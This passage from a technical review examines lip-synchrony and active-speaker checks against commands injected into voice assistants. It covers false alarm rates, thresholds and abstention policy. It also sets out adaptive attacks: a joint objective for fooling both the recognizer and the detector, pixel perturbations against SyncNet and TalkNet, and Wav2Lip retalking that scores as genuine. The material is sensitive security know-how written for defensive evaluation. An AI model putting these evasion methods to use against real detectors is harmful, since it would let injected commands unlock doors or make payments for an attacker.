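To correct the problem, Wuerkaixi and colleagues added false pairs during training. They took the video vectors V of one person talking and the audio vectors A′ of another, and trained the network to answer "not speaking" for every frame:

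loss = BCE(f(V, A), y) + β · BCE(f(V, A′), 0)

Here f is the part of the network that combines the streams, y is the correct label for each frame of the original pair, and BCE is binary cross-entropy. The weight β was 1. They also added information about each vector's position in time, because the step that combined TalkNet's two streams did not otherwise account for order.

| Detector | ASW, original | ASW, half with swapped speech |
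|---|---|---|
| TalkNet | 96.6% | 55.3% |
| SyncNet | 92.4% | 87.2% |
| Retrained TalkNet | 97.4% | 87.4% |

The false pairs accounted for nearly all the improvement. The retrained network scored 56.2 percent on the swapped speech without them, but still scored 84.1 percent when only the position information was removed. SyncNet did almost as well as the retrained TalkNet because its training had included mismatched examples from the start.

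These figures measure ranking over many frames, so they don't translate directly into a detection rate for commands. They do show that a highly rated speaker detector may not reject injected speech. The evaluation has to include people who are talking while a different voice plays.

### What newer detectors add

The best current results come from Wang and Van hamme (2026), in *ROAM-ASD*. Their detector processes the full face and a close crop of the mouth separately, using a mouth encoder from the lip reader Auto-AVSR and an audio encoder from Whisper. It scored 99.3 percent on ASW and 96.5 percent on AVA, but only 87.9 percent on UniTalk, a newer collection with crowded scenes, background noise and underrepresented languages.

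Their evaluation includes a section of WASD, another collection of difficult footage, in which interfering human voices resemble an injected command. ROAM-ASD scored 96.3 percent there, compared with 84.7 percent for the best earlier system. Wang and Van hamme cite Roxo and colleagues, who found that leading detectors failed when a visible person moved their lips slightly while someone outside the picture spoke. A hidden loudspeaker would create the same situation if the user smiled or licked their lips while it played.

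However, Wang and Van hamme did not repeat the swapped-speech test. Their detector may compare lips and sound more closely than TalkNet, or it may have become better at telling speech-like lip movements from other mouth movements. The second ability would help against a command played while the user is smiling, but not against one played while the user is talking to someone.

During training, they also removed the sound, the face or the mouth at random, so the network learned to answer from incomplete input. This is useful for labelling videos but risky in a security check. If a hand covers the user's mouth, the assistant should treat the command as unverified rather than rely on the network's guess from the remaining input.

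No training method can fully replace the face. Wang and Van hamme point out that sound alone can show that someone is speaking but not which person it is. A phone lying on a table may record a command clearly while its camera shows only the ceiling. Even when the face is visible, the evidence may be poor. *Ensembling Synchronisation-based and Face-Voice Association Paradigms for Robust Active Speaker Detection* (2025) notes that detectors such as TalkNet need clear lip motion and clean audio throughout.

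### A camera defence that does not look at lips

MFF, a defence for voice assistants, could easily be mistaken for an earlier lip check because of how Liu and colleagues describe it in their paper on SUAD, an ultrasonic attack through a tabletop. They say it uses synchronized video and audio to detect attacks, and object that it needs high-precision sensors. The original MFF paper describes something quite different.

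*Trustworthy Sensor Fusion against Inaudible Command Attacks in Advanced Driver-Assistance Systems* (Guan, Pan and colleagues, 2023) presents MFF, a system for self-driving cars. MFF uses two road-facing cameras to test whether a spoken "go" or "stop" suits the traffic scene. One neural network encodes the command, another encodes the left and right camera images, and the system combines the encodings to classify the command as safe or unsafe.

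The researchers made 4,000 examples by pairing words from a public collection of speech commands with images from Audi driving videos, which they chose by the car's speed. "Go" counted as unsafe when the car was stationary and safe at 5 to 10 kilometres an hour. "Stop" counted as safe at 15 to 20 kilometres an hour and unsafe above 25. The best version classified 92.25 percent of the examples correctly.

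None of the examples contained an ultrasonic signal, so this figure measures how well MFF judges whether a command fits the scene, not how well it detects injected speech. An attacker's "stop" would pass whenever stopping looked safe, and a passenger's genuine "stop" could fail in an emergency at high speed.

An earlier system worked the same way with traffic signs. Guan, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Sensor Fusion Algorithms Against Voice Command Attacks in Autonomous Vehicles*, paired the words "go", "left", "right" and "stop" with 1,200 images of German signs. Accuracy was up to 99.0 percent on matching pairs and 89.2 percent on the mismatched pairs that represented attacks. They warned that misread camera images would cause false alarms, which could become a problem for drivers if frequent.

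A scene check has an advantage over a lip check because it doesn't require a view of the person speaking. But it only works for commands that the surroundings could contradict. For example, a picture of a road can't show whether the driver really asked to call a particular number.

### Closer precedents

The idea of comparing a voice with a visible mouth predates these systems. *Text-Dependent Audiovisual Synchrony Detection for Spoofing Detection* applies it to person recognition, where an impostor may present false recordings. It describes earlier methods that looked for correlation between features of the sound, such as its energy, and features of the mouth, such as its height and width or the movement of its pixels.

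Meng, Zhu and colleagues state in *Liveness Detection for Voice User Interface via Wireless Signals in IoT Environment* that a false command to a voice assistant has no corresponding mouth movement, because a machine generates it. They sensed mouth movements through changes in Wi-Fi signals rather than with a camera, because video could reveal the user's daily behaviour. Their results support this principle but don't show how well a camera would perform.

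No published study appears to have tested a camera-based lip check against real commands sent by ultrasound, laser or hidden loudspeaker. The soundtrack experiments are a reasonable substitute when the injected speech reaches the recording clearly and the user's own voice is absent. However, ultrasonic attacks can distort the speech, which might lower a synchrony score further or make syllable timing harder to measure.

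### When the user is already talking

The check protects users most easily when they are silent, because closed lips during a command are strong evidence that the voice came from elsewhere. But an attacker who can watch or listen to the room could wait until the user starts talking. If the hidden command overlaps with the user's speech, the recording contains one voice that matches the lips and another that doesn't.

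The swapped-speech tests removed the original voice, but in a mixture, the user's speech could keep the synchrony score high while the recognizer transcribes the attacker's command. However, the command usually has to be loud enough in the recording for the recognizer to transcribe it instead of the user's speech.

That loudness may also lower the synchrony score. Loud background noise did so in tests by de Oliveira and colleagues, although competing speech could affect SyncNet differently. A system that blocks commands with low scores would also reject genuine commands when another person or a television is loud enough to interfere.

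The user's voice could provide additional evidence. *Target Active Speaker Detection with Audio-visual Cues* (Jiang, Tao and colleagues, 2023) gave TalkNet a reference recording of the person on screen, so it could check the voice as well as the lip movements. This raised mean average precision on AVA by 1.6 percentage points. An assistant that already has a recording of its user could use the same method to reject a stranger's voice while the user is talking. This would offer little protection against SUAD, which imitates the user's voice.

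A transcript check compares the lip movements with the recognizer's output instead of the recorded sound. If the user says "see you tomorrow" while a hidden voice says "open the garage", and the recognizer outputs only the command, the command should match the lips poorly even though part of the recorded sound matches them well. The lip reader uses only video, so the overlapping voices would not affect it. It would still make its usual errors, which are frequent on short, conversational speech.

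## How often is genuine speech rejected, and why?

No published study appears to have measured how often a lip check would reject genuine commands to a voice assistant. In the test by Zong and colleagues, C-MIND flagged 0.9 percent of genuine videos and SyncNet an implausible 74 percent. But those videos were all excerpts from TED talks, and C-MIND's threshold came from recordings in the same collection. Users of a real product speak in dark rooms, look away from the camera and cover their mouths. SyncNet's scores for genuine speech in other footage give some idea of how these conditions affect rejection, as do error rates from lip reading, active speaker detection and deepfake detection.

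### Genuine speech in different footage

Nayak and colleagues compiled SyncNet's average scores for several collections and added their own measurements from *Heroes*, an American television series:

| Footage | Distance | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| BBC television (LRS2) | 6.74 | 7.84 |
| GRID sentences | 6.87 | 7.68 |
| TED talks (LRS3) | 6.96 | 7.59 |
| Celebrity videos (VoxCeleb2) | 7.51 | 7.00 |
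| Angela Merkel's podcasts, in German | 7.81 | 6.29 |
| *Heroes*, speaker on screen, original English | 8.6 | 3.6 |
| *Heroes*, speaker on screen, German dub | 10.5 | 1.9 |
| *Heroes*, speaker off screen, original English | 9.7 | 1.5 |

The average confidence for genuine speech in *Heroes* is about half that for the standard English collections. A threshold of 4, which would suit TED talks, is above this average. The scores had a standard deviation of 2.0, so if they roughly follow a bell curve, this threshold would reject about 58 percent of the actors' own lines. A threshold of 1 would reject about 10 percent of them, but would catch 16 percent of the dubbed lines.

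Nayak and colleagues attribute the low scores to the variety of poses, lighting and camera perspectives, and possibly to flaws from video encoding, but they did not measure these causes separately. The music and sound effects in a television soundtrack could also contribute, since loud noise lowered the confidence of genuine clips in the tests by de Oliveira and colleagues. Scores can be low even without varied camera work. In the same tests, the clean NTCD-TIMIT recordings, in which people read sentences aloud, averaged only 2.62.

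Most of the drop between the original *Heroes* and its German dub can't be due to the language, because Merkel's German podcasts scored 6.29. The dubbed words don't fit the actors' lip movements. Legitimate dubbing therefore causes false alarms for a service that captions or moderates uploaded films. The check correctly detects that the visible actor did not say those words, but nobody is attacking the recognizer. A service could exempt videos labelled as dubbed, but an attacker could then apply that label to a video with a false soundtrack.

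### Turned and tilted faces

Nayak and colleagues also found that SyncNet's scores were largely independent of how far the speaker's face turned sideways, nodded or tilted. They tested this on part of LRS3 and on the Merkel podcasts, which show her face at only moderate angles.

LRS3 contains strongly turned faces. In *GLip*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) sorted its test clips by viewing conditions, with one category for faces turned 60 to 90 degrees. But Nayak and colleagues do not report how many such faces were in their sample, so their result is good evidence that moderate turns do little harm and weaker evidence about faces in profile.

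The GLip study measured how often lip readers misread words in each category. The table shows the word error rates on LRS3 for a version of Auto-AVSR that had much less training data than the one Jain and Harte tested:

| Condition | Easiest | Middle | Hardest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sideways turn: 0–30°, 30–60°, 60–90° | 33.2% | 39.3% | 37.6% |
| Sharpness: clear, medium, blurry | 30.2% | 35.0% | 47.3% |
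| Light: moderate, bright, dark | 34.3% | 37.1% | 37.5% |
| Mouth: uncovered, covered | 34.0% | – | 41.0% |

Turning the head made a difference of only a few percentage points here. On LRS2, though, one of the lip readers misread 47 percent of words at the largest angles and 28 percent at the smallest. The side view was similarly damaging in Jain and Harte's tests. A profile still shows when the lips open and close, so a synchrony check may be less affected than a transcript check, which needs finer detail.

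None of these figures is a false alarm rate. No one appears to have published false alarm rates for lip checks at different face angles or light levels.

### Dim light, blur and compression

Blur had the largest effect in the table, and darkness had a fairly small one. However, professional crews film TED talks and BBC programmes, so their dark clips are probably brighter than a bedroom with the lamp off. Darkness also causes blur, because a camera needs a longer exposure in dim light and the lips move during it. *Landmark Guided Visual Feature Extractor for Visual Speech Recognition with Limited Resource* (2025) warns that changes in lighting can blur the outline of the lips, but gives no figure for the effect.

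Lip reading can become very inaccurate when several difficulties occur at once. Wang, Yang and colleagues collected clips from 20 Chinese films, in which the lighting, blur and head angle varied and some mouths were covered. Their best system got 85 percent of the characters wrong. Under these conditions, a transcript check would find disagreement in almost every genuine utterance.

Active speaker detectors have improved a great deal in poor footage. Wang and Van hamme report that on the surveillance footage in the WASD collection, their ROAM-ASD had a mean average precision of 96.2 percent, while Light-ASD, the best earlier system on the collection as a whole, had 77.9 percent. In good conditions, the scores were 99.6 and 97.8 percent. Mean average precision measures ranking, so these scores don't show how many genuine speakers a fixed threshold would reject.

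The evidence on compression comes from deepfake detection. *LADDER* (Chen and Xu, 2026) describes a detector that tracks 64 points around the lips and uses neither the image itself nor the sound. When the videos were compressed more strongly, its AUC fell from 0.917 to 0.728, and the AUC of LIPINC-V2, which examines images of the mouth, fell from 0.943 to 0.726. Both detectors look for flaws in generated mouths, and compression can hide those flaws, so the drop may reflect missed fakes more than rejected genuine videos.

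LipFD is closer to a synchrony check because it compares the lips with the sound. *Lips Are Lying* (Liu, She and colleagues, 2024) reports an average AUC of 0.886 for it across five levels of compression. Blurring and pixelation, which imitates low resolution, reduced its performance more than compression did.

### Covered mouths

A hand, a cup or a microphone can hide the lips for part of a command, and a mask hides them throughout. In *Restoring Speaking Lips from Occlusion for Audio-Visual Speech Recognition*, Wang, Pan and colleagues pasted objects over the mouth in about 30 percent of video frames. When the speech was 10 decibels louder than the noise, the recognizer AV-HuBERT got 3.5 percent of words wrong with or without the covering. When the noise was 5 decibels louder than the speech, the covering raised the error rate from 10.6 to 13.9 percent. A lip check cannot rely on the sound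 alone when the lips are hidden, as the recognizer can, because it has to compare the two.

Wang, Pan and colleagues then trained a program to redraw the hidden lips, which reduced the error rate to 11.9 percent. This helps recognition but would be a mistake in a security check. The program bases the redrawn lips on the sound, so they would tend to match an injected command too. Its method of finding frames where the lips are covered would be more useful, because a check could ignore those frames.

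The same problem affects a newer way of handling hidden faces. In *Beyond Visible Speakers*, Wang and Van hamme (2026) extended ROAM-ASD to consider everyone in view together. With 75 percent of one person's images removed, the extended version's mean average precision for that person was 3 to 13 percentage points higher than the original's, depending on the collection. Other people's faces can help because if everyone else's lips are still, the hidden person is probably talking. But a hidden loudspeaker would produce the same evidence, and the detector could attribute its command to the person whose face is covered.

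Speakers can be hard to check even when their mouths are uncovered. *Ariadne's Thread of LipSync* (2026) describes a deepfake detector that relates lip movements to head movements. The detector became less reliable when speakers kept still or looked down for a long time, as well as when something covered their faces. All three conditions might apply to someone reading from a phone.

### Short commands

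SyncNet's confidence scores vary more for short clips, which is enough on its own to cause false alarms. Suppose genuine four-second commands have an average confidence of 7.6 with a standard deviation of 1.5. If the scores follow a bell curve, a threshold of 4 would reject 0.8 percent of them. One-second commands with the same average would have twice the standard deviation if random variation averages out as it does for independent measurements, and the same threshold would reject 11.5 percent.

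Nayak and colleagues examined the *Heroes* clips in which the German dub had a smaller synchrony distance than the original English. These clips lasted 1.17 seconds on average, and half were no longer than a second.

A different network could make the scores steadier. In *Audio-Visual Speech Representation Expert for Enhanced Talking Face Video Generation and Evaluation*, Yaman, Eyiokur and colleagues plotted scores for genuine LRS2 clips. The scores from Prajwal and colleagues' version of SyncNet fluctuated widely, while those from AV-HuBERT were higher and steadier. The comparison also needs mismatched clips to show whether AV-HuBERT separates them from genuine clips better, because a network that gave every clip the same high score would be steady but detect nothing.

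### Delay between sound and picture

Liu, She and colleagues tested LipFD on an Android phone while they controlled the network delay. They recorded video calls on WeChat, a Chinese messaging app, and streamed video, then divided the recordings into five-second clips. The table shows the detector's accuracy:

| Delay and language | WeChat calls | Streamed video |
|---|---|---|
| 100 ms, English | 81.7% | 90.2% |
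| 200 ms, English | 71.3% | 82.2% |
| 500 ms, English | 52.9% | 61.0% |
| 100 ms, Chinese | 72.5% | 74.4% |

In calls, the sound reportedly falls gradually behind the picture, whereas streamed video mostly loses sharpness. The accuracy figures combine missed fakes and rejected genuine clips, so the false alarm rate is unknown. Each recording was also only a minute long, which yields just 12 separate five-second clips.

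SyncNet should handle a constant delay better, because its search for the best time shift would cover even the longest delay in the table. The search would not fully correct a delay that changed during the command, since no single shift would fit the whole clip.

A stricter check that also rejects unusual offsets must be calibrated to each device's normal offset. Niu and Mak, in *On the Audio-visual Synchronization for Lip-to-Speech Synthesis*, used SyncNet to measure offsets in public datasets that researchers often assume are synchronized. Most clips in GRID and TCD-TIMIT were within 40 milliseconds, or one video frame, of perfect alignment. In Lip2Wav, most speakers were off by about 80 milliseconds, and one was off by 200 to 250 milliseconds. A check that required perfect alignment could reject nearly all of that speaker's genuine speech.

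Frame rate can cause a similar error. Chen and Xu point out that 25 frames last one second at 25 frames a second but only 0.83 seconds at 30. If a program fed SyncNet video at 30 frames a second without converting it, each five-frame input would cover 0.17 seconds of lip movement but be paired with 0.2 seconds of sound, and the mismatch would grow over the command. Converting the video to 25 frames a second avoids this.

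### Differences between speakers and languages

Some people's lips match their speech less clearly than others', even in the same recording conditions. Niu and Mak report SyncNet confidence scores from 5.9 to 7.6 for four GRID speakers, all filmed in a laboratory. The lowest and highest scores both belong to women, so this small sample doesn't suggest a simple difference between the sexes. Three professional lipspeakers in TCD-TIMIT scored from 5.8 to 8.0. Scores in Lip2Wav varied more, from 4.0 to 8.3, but differences in the recordings may account for part of that range.

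Chen and Xu found that the amount of lip movement in genuine videos varied by a factor of 2.2 between the 10th and 90th percentiles. When a speaker barely opens their mouth, a synchrony check has less movement to compare with the sound.

LipFD was less accurate in Chinese than in English at the same delay. Liu, She and colleagues suggest that Chinese has a more complex relationship between lips and sound, but they trained the detector on LRS3, which is mainly English, so its unfamiliarity with Chinese could explain the difference just as well. *Revisiting Active Speaker Detection* (2025), which introduced the UniTalk collection, reports that detectors with nearly perfect results on film clips do much worse with more varied languages, noise and crowds. On UniTalk, ROAM-ASD scored 91.6 percent for underrepresented languages and 90.6 percent with background noise, but 81.2 percent when the difficulties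 were combined, so language alone was not its main problem.

*Landmark Guided Visual Feature Extractor* also warns that lip-reading models with little training data can perform worse when the mix of races and genders changes, but again gives no measurement. No published study appears to report a lip check's false alarm rate by accent, facial hair or speech disorder. These groups are worth testing because a beard can hide the edge of the lips, and facial paralysis or some speech disorders can limit lip movement.

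An average can hide such a problem. If 3 percent of users have a false alarm rate of 20 percent and everyone else has a rate of 0.4 percent, the overall rate is about 1 percent. If someone in the smaller group gave thirty commands a day, the system would reject about six of them. Some of these users may depend on voice control because they find a keyboard or touchscreen difficult to use.

### When attacks are rare

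Even a low false alarm rate produces mostly false alarms if attacks are rare. Let π be the share of utterances that are attacks, d the detection rate and f the false alarm rate. The probability that an alarm is real is

P(attack | alarm) = πd / (πd + (1 − π)f).

Suppose one utterance in 10,000 is an attack. The table assumes that the check catches every attack, which is the best case for the defender:

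| False alarm rate | False alarms | Attacks caught | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | about 2,500 | 1 | 0.04% |
| 1% | about 100 | 1 | 1% |
| 0.01% | about 1 | 1 | 50% |

The 25 percent rate follows from an average F1 score of 0.75 if both kinds of error are equally common. A household that gives thirty commands a day would take 11 months to reach 10,000 utterances. At a 1 percent rejection rate, it would have a command wrongly refused about every three days.

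Real detectors also miss attacks. Under the bell-curve assumption, SyncNet set to a false alarm rate of 1 percent would catch 10 to 30 percent of the iterative attacks by Ma and colleagues. It would raise 330 to 1,000 false alarms for each attack it caught. For replaced speech, C-MIND's results imply about 100 false alarms per attack caught.

Many more false alarms are acceptable if the assistant responds by asking "Did you mean to unlock the door?" than if it locks the account. A developer could also reduce false alarms by applying the check only to dangerous commands. If these made up 2 percent of a household's 10,000 utterances over 11 months, a 1 percent false alarm rate would cause two false alarms in that time.

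### Setting the threshold for the conditions

Thresholds transfer poorly between recording conditions. Chen and Xu set their detector's threshold to flag 1 percent of genuine videos in the collection they used for training. The same threshold flagged 15 to 26 percent of genuine videos in another English collection, and 35 to 78 percent in a third, depending on which of seven languages people spoke. The third collection differed in its sources and frame rates as well as in language. Their detector doesn't use the audio, but synchrony scores show a similar shift between TED talks and television drama.

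Twenty genuine videos from the new setting were enough to bring the false alarm rate down to at most 3.5 percent. A voice assistant could collect such videos during setup by asking the owner to read some sentences aloud in the rooms where they will use it. The simplest method is to set the threshold just below the lowest of n genuine scores. The expected false alarm rate is then 1 / (n + 1), which falls from 4.8 percent with 20 recordings to 1 percent with 99.

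A program could keep separate thresholds for bright and dim light, or for short and long commands. This would make the false alarm rate similar across these conditions, but not the detection rate. Where genuine scores are low and scattered, the threshold has to be so low that most mismatched speech also passes, as the *Heroes* figures illustrate. An attacker would then have the best chance of success in dim light.

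### Letting the check abstain

When the video is too poor to judge, the program can abstain instead of returning an unreliable score. It would first check the size and sharpness of the mouth, the lighting, the angle of the face and the number of frames in which the lips are visible. This check should not use the synchrony score itself, because a program that abstained whenever the score looked doubtful would abstain on many of the attacks.

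A security check should also count frames where mouth tracking fails as missing evidence, especially when a whole command lasts only a second or two. ROAM-ASD estimates the mouth's position when tracking fails for less than a second, which is sensible for labelling videos, but Chen and Xu leave such gaps empty because filling them in adds false movement.

The harm from abstaining depends on what the assistant does next. The table covers a hypothetical case in which 85 percent of commands come with usable video. On those commands, the check flags 1 percent of genuine speech and 93 percent of attacks, about what C-MIND achieved for replaced speech from new speakers.

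| Response to unusable video | Genuine commands refused, per 10,000 | Extra confirmations | Attacks stopped at a random moment | Attacks stopped when the attacker waits for unusable video |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow the command | 85 | 0 | 79% | 0% |
| Refuse the command | 1,585 | 0 | 94% | 100% |
| Ask for confirmation | 85 | 1,500 | 94% | 100% |

Allowing unverified commands keeps refusals low, but an attacker can easily avoid the check by waiting until the lights are off or the owner leaves the room. A laser attack through a window works even when no one is in the room. Refusing all unverified commands would make the assistant useless at night. Asking for confirmation stops the attack only if the attacker can't answer, so the user should confirm with a tap or a code rather than a spoken "yes". To limit the inconvenience, the assistant could set a timer or play music without confirmation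 and require it only for doors, payments and messages.

The extended version of ROAM-ASD offers another fallback. Given one to three recordings of a person's voice, each up to three seconds long, it can estimate whether that person is speaking even when no face is visible. The assistant could then skip some confirmations, but skipping them for dangerous commands would be unsafe because attacks such as SUAD imitate the owner's voice.

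### Asking the user to repeat

Asking the speaker to repeat a command helps when the check failed by chance, for example because a hand passed in front of the mouth. If the check wrongly flags 1 percent of genuine commands and the errors are independent, it will flag both attempts only once in 10,000 times.

Errors caused by the room or the speaker are likely to recur when the user tries again. Suppose 5 percent of commands come from a dark kitchen, where the check fails half the time, and it never fails elsewhere. The overall false alarm rate is 2.5 percent. Allowing a second attempt in the same kitchen lowers it to 1.25 percent, but if the errors were independent, it would fall to 0.06 percent. The assistant should therefore say what went wrong, for example by asking the user to turn on a light or face the camera.

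A second attempt also gives the attacker another chance. If the check misses 7 percent of attacks, an attacker who can try twice succeeds 13.5 percent of the time. But a silent attack becomes harder to hide, because anyone in the room will hear the assistant ask them to repeat a command they never gave.

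## Can an attacker alter the video so that the check passes?

An attacker who can edit the video can get past a synchrony check by redrawing the speaker's mouth to fit the false speech. Retalking programs do this automatically, and their videos score about as well on SyncNet as genuine ones. The attacker could also leave the mouth movements unchanged and alter the pixels imperceptibly so that the detector gives the wrong answer. There is much less evidence on how well that works against a recognizer and a detector at once.

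### Fooling the recognizer and the detector together

An ordinary attack lowers only the recognizer's loss for the false text. An adaptive attack, designed with knowledge of the detector, adds a second loss:

minimize L(f(a + δₐ, v + δᵥ), t) + λ · K(a + δₐ, v + δᵥ), with |δₐ| ≤ εₐ and |δᵥ| ≤ εᵥ

Here, a is the audio, v is the video, and δₐ and δᵥ are the changes to them. The limits εₐ and εᵥ cap the change to each audio sample and each pixel. L is small when the recognizer f outputs the false text t, K is small when the detector passes the clip, and λ sets the balance between them. If the check flags clips with a synchrony confidence C below a threshold τ, the attacker could use K = max(τ − C, 0). With a threshold of 4 and a confidence of 2.5, K is 1.5. Once the confidence reaches 4, K is zero and the attacker can focus on lowering L.

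The two terms conflict when a change that helps with one hurts the other. Suppose their gradients both have length 1 and the angle between them is θ. A small step of size s against the combined gradient then lowers L by

s · (1 + λ cos θ).

With λ = 1, L falls by the full s if the gradients are perpendicular, by half of s if cos θ is −0.5, and not at all if the gradients are opposite. One second of sound has 16,000 samples, and two random directions in a space with that many dimensions are almost perpendicular, with a typical cosine of about 0.008. A serious conflict would therefore arise only if the recognizer and the detector relied on the same features of the sound, such as the pauses between words. No one appears to have measured the angle between the gradients of a recognizer and SyncNet.

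If the recognizer uses only sound, the pixels don't affect L. The attacker can first compute the noise that produces the false text, then adjust the pixels to restore any synchrony that the noise destroyed. An audiovisual recognizer makes this harder because each pixel affects both terms.

A transcript check creates even less conflict for the attacker, who wants the recognizer and the lip reader to output the same false sentence. If the recognizer uses only sound, the attacker can mount two separate, ordinary attacks, altering the sound to fool the recognizer and the pixels to fool the lip reader. *FATALRead* (Gupta, Gupta and Rahtu, 2022) presented a way to fool lip-reading models. The attacker can also leave the video unaltered by choosing a false word that looks like the spoken one, such as "Matt" for "Pat".

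In *DARE*, the closest precedent for a joint attack, Mishra, Gupta and Gupta (2021) attacked an audiovisual recognizer and a detection network together. They used LRW, the collection of single-word BBC clips on which Ma and colleagues had tested their synchrony check. Ma and colleagues' own attacks targeted only the recognizer, so their detection results are weak evidence of how the check would perform against an attacker who knows about it. But LRW is a fairly easy setting for an attacker, who needs to change only one word and can alter the pixels as well as the sound. Changing a whole sentence, or altering only the sound, could be much harder.

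*Rethinking Audio-Visual Adversarial Vulnerability from Temporal and Modality Perspectives* (2025) describes an attack that deliberately makes sound and image disagree, in order to mislead networks that identify events in videos. A synchrony check might catch an attack like this on a speech recognizer. An attacker who adapts to the check needs to make the sound and image agree.

### Worsening SyncNet's score is easier than improving it

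Nayak and colleagues tried to raise and lower SyncNet's score by changing the pixels of genuine videos from Angela Merkel's podcasts. In a one-step attack, a change of 3 brightness levels per pixel raised the synchrony distance by 1.5 on average, about the difference between clips that people had judged well synchronized and clips they had judged badly synchronized. The picture looked no different, and the change was smaller than the tightest video limit of 4 in the experiment by Ma and colleagues.

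Nayak and colleagues could lower the distance only very slightly, and only with changes of less than one brightness level, which ordinary video files would round away. Steps larger than 1 increased the distance. The researchers suggest that genuine clips are already close to the smallest possible distance, so a large step overshoots it.

For example, suppose the distance depends on a single pixel and equals 7 + (z − 100)² / 10, where z is the pixel's brightness, now 101. The distance is 7.1, and the gradient correctly indicates that the pixel should be darker. Darkening it by 1 lowers the distance to 7.0, but darkening it by 3 raises it to 7.4. An iterative attack would recalculate the gradient after each small step and reverse direction if it overshot. It could also change some pixels by 3 and others by 1 or not at all.

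The result therefore doesn't rule out that attackers can improve a synchrony score, because the videos already matched their sound and had little room for improvement. An attacker who has replaced the soundtrack starts with a much larger distance and has more room to reduce it, though invisible pixel changes may be too weak to do so. With adversarial audio, the attacker would only have to offset the effect of the added noise.

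Nayak and colleagues also tried to lower only the distance, but many checks use the confidence instead. Even if the smallest distance can't fall any further, an attacker might raise the confidence by increasing the distances at the wrong shifts. A better test would start with mismatched or noisy clips, take many small steps and try to raise the confidence.

An attacker with a different goal, discrediting a genuine recording, could alter the video's pixels slightly so that a synchrony check flags it, which is the easy direction. Raising the distance by 1.5 would bring the average Merkel clip to about 9.3, between the averages for the original English version of *Heroes* and its German dub.

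### What happened to an active speaker detector

In *Push-Pull*, Chen and colleagues made stronger attacks on TalkNet. This evidence is indirect because TalkNet is an active speaker detector and the attack did not also have to fool a speech recognizer. They set separate limits on the changes to the sound and the pixels, as in the joint objective, and optimized both together over many steps.

Altering the sound alone barely lowered TalkNet's mean average precision, while altering the video alone lowered it to 77 percent and altering both lowered it to 65.2 percent. Half the clips showed someone speaking, so random ranking would give roughly 50 percent. An attacker who can alter the video is therefore much more dangerous to this detector than one who can alter only the sound, although the tight limit on changes to the sound may exaggerate the difference.

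These figures combine two kinds of error. TalkNet could rate a speaking person as silent, or a silent person as speaking. Only the second error would let an injected command through, and the overall score does not show how often it occurred.

The choice of attack algorithm made little difference. In a second comparison on a different selection of clips, three iterative methods reduced TalkNet's score to between 47.8 and 49.5 percent. One method added momentum, so each step partly followed the direction of earlier steps. Another started from several random perturbations and kept the most damaging result.

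The attacker's knowledge of the model mattered far more. Attacks that Chen and colleagues computed on close variants of TalkNet barely affected the original. An attacker with full access did the most damage by using the training loss, which includes separate predictions from the sound and the video, rather than only the final prediction.

A developer could gain some protection by training a private detector. The original SyncNet does not offer this protection because its code and trained weights are public. Even a private detector can leak information if an attacker can submit many altered clips and learn which ones pass.

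### Training a detector to resist

Chen and colleagues also tried to make TalkNet more robust. One standard defence, adversarial training, adds attacked clips with their correct labels to the training data. Their own method instead adds losses that rearrange the network's internal vectors. The best pair of losses works as follows:

- In each stream, one loss pushes the average vector for speaking frames away from the average vector for non-speaking frames.
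- The other pulls the sound vector and the face vector for the same frame closer together.

The idea is that an attacker with a fixed limit can't move a clip across a wider gap. The table shows mean average precision. The clean scores cover the whole evaluation set, but the attacked scores cover only clips that every version classified correctly before the attack.

| Training | Clean clips | Attacked clips |
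|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.6% | 47.8% |
| Adversarial training, best version | 92.2% | 60.0% |
| Two added losses | 91.8% | 93.2% |
| Two added losses and adversarial training, best version | 91.7% | 99.97% |

The gain is large, and performance on clean clips falls by less than one percentage point. But the attack used TalkNet's ordinary classification loss without adapting that loss to the new defence. Some defences appear strong because they leave the attacker with very small or misleading gradients, although harmful perturbations still exist. A convincing test would use more attack steps and include an attack aimed at the internal vectors.

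Another reason to doubt that a wider gap is the whole explanation is that two losses that help separately largely cancel each other out when combined. Pushing the two averages apart raised the attacked score to 81.0 percent when used alone. A different loss, which aligns the average sound vector with the average face vector, raised it to 74.0 percent. Together they gave only 49.3 percent, hardly better than no defence.

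A synchrony check could not use the best pair unchanged, because the second loss also pulls together the sound and face vectors for frames in which the visible person isn't speaking. In some of those frames, another person's voice is audible while the visible person's lips are still, and a synchrony check needs to keep those vectors apart.

### How retalking programs learn to match the sound

A small perturbation to the video leaves the original mouth movements in place, so the attacker relies on an error in the detector. Retalking instead changes the mouth movements to match the new audio. Wav2Lip, a program by Prajwal and colleagues, does this using a video and a new speech recording. For each frame, it takes the original face and a copy with the lower half blanked out, then generates a face with a new mouth. The head position stays the same, so the program can paste the generated face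 back into the video.

During training, Wav2Lip minimizes a weighted sum of three losses:

0.90 · reconstruction + 0.03 · synchrony + 0.07 · realism

The reconstruction loss compares the generated pixels with the real ones, but it is a weak guide to lip movement because the lips contribute less than 4 percent of it. The realism loss comes from a second network that learns to distinguish real faces from generated ones. For the synchrony loss, a modified SyncNet examines five generated frames at a time and returns a probability P that they match the sound. The loss is the average of −log P, which is 0.11 when P is 0.9 and 2.30 when P is 0.1.

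This resembles an adaptive attack on a synchrony check, but the optimization happens once, during training. Afterwards the program can fit almost any face to any speech without calculating a new perturbation.

Prajwal and colleagues kept the synchrony network fixed while they trained the generator. When they also trained the network on generated faces, its accuracy at spotting mismatched pairs fell from 91.6 to 73.6 percent. They believe it started relying on visual flaws instead of comparing lips with sound. The generator then learned less from it, and the SyncNet confidence of the finished videos fell from 7.79 to 3.51. An attacker can therefore train a generator very effectively against a fixed detector that works well.

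The next table compares YouTube videos with their original speech, with randomly chosen speech, and with randomly chosen speech after Wav2Lip redrew the lips to match it. Fourteen people rated how well the lips matched the sound, with 5 as the best score. The Wav2Lip figures are for the version without the realism loss.

| Video | SyncNet distance | SyncNet confidence | Human rating |
|---|---|---|---|
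| Original speech | 7.77 | 7.05 | 4.83 |
| Random speech, real lips | 17.12 | 2.01 | 0.15 |
| Random speech, redrawn lips | 6.69 | 8.22 | 4.24 |

SyncNet rated the retalked videos as better matches than the genuine ones, although people did not. It also scored retalked clips higher on TED talks from LRS3, with an average confidence of 7.89, compared with 7.59 for genuine clips. A check that flags low scores would pass most of these fakes. Flagging high scores would not help much, because the averages are so close that the check would reject many genuine speakers.

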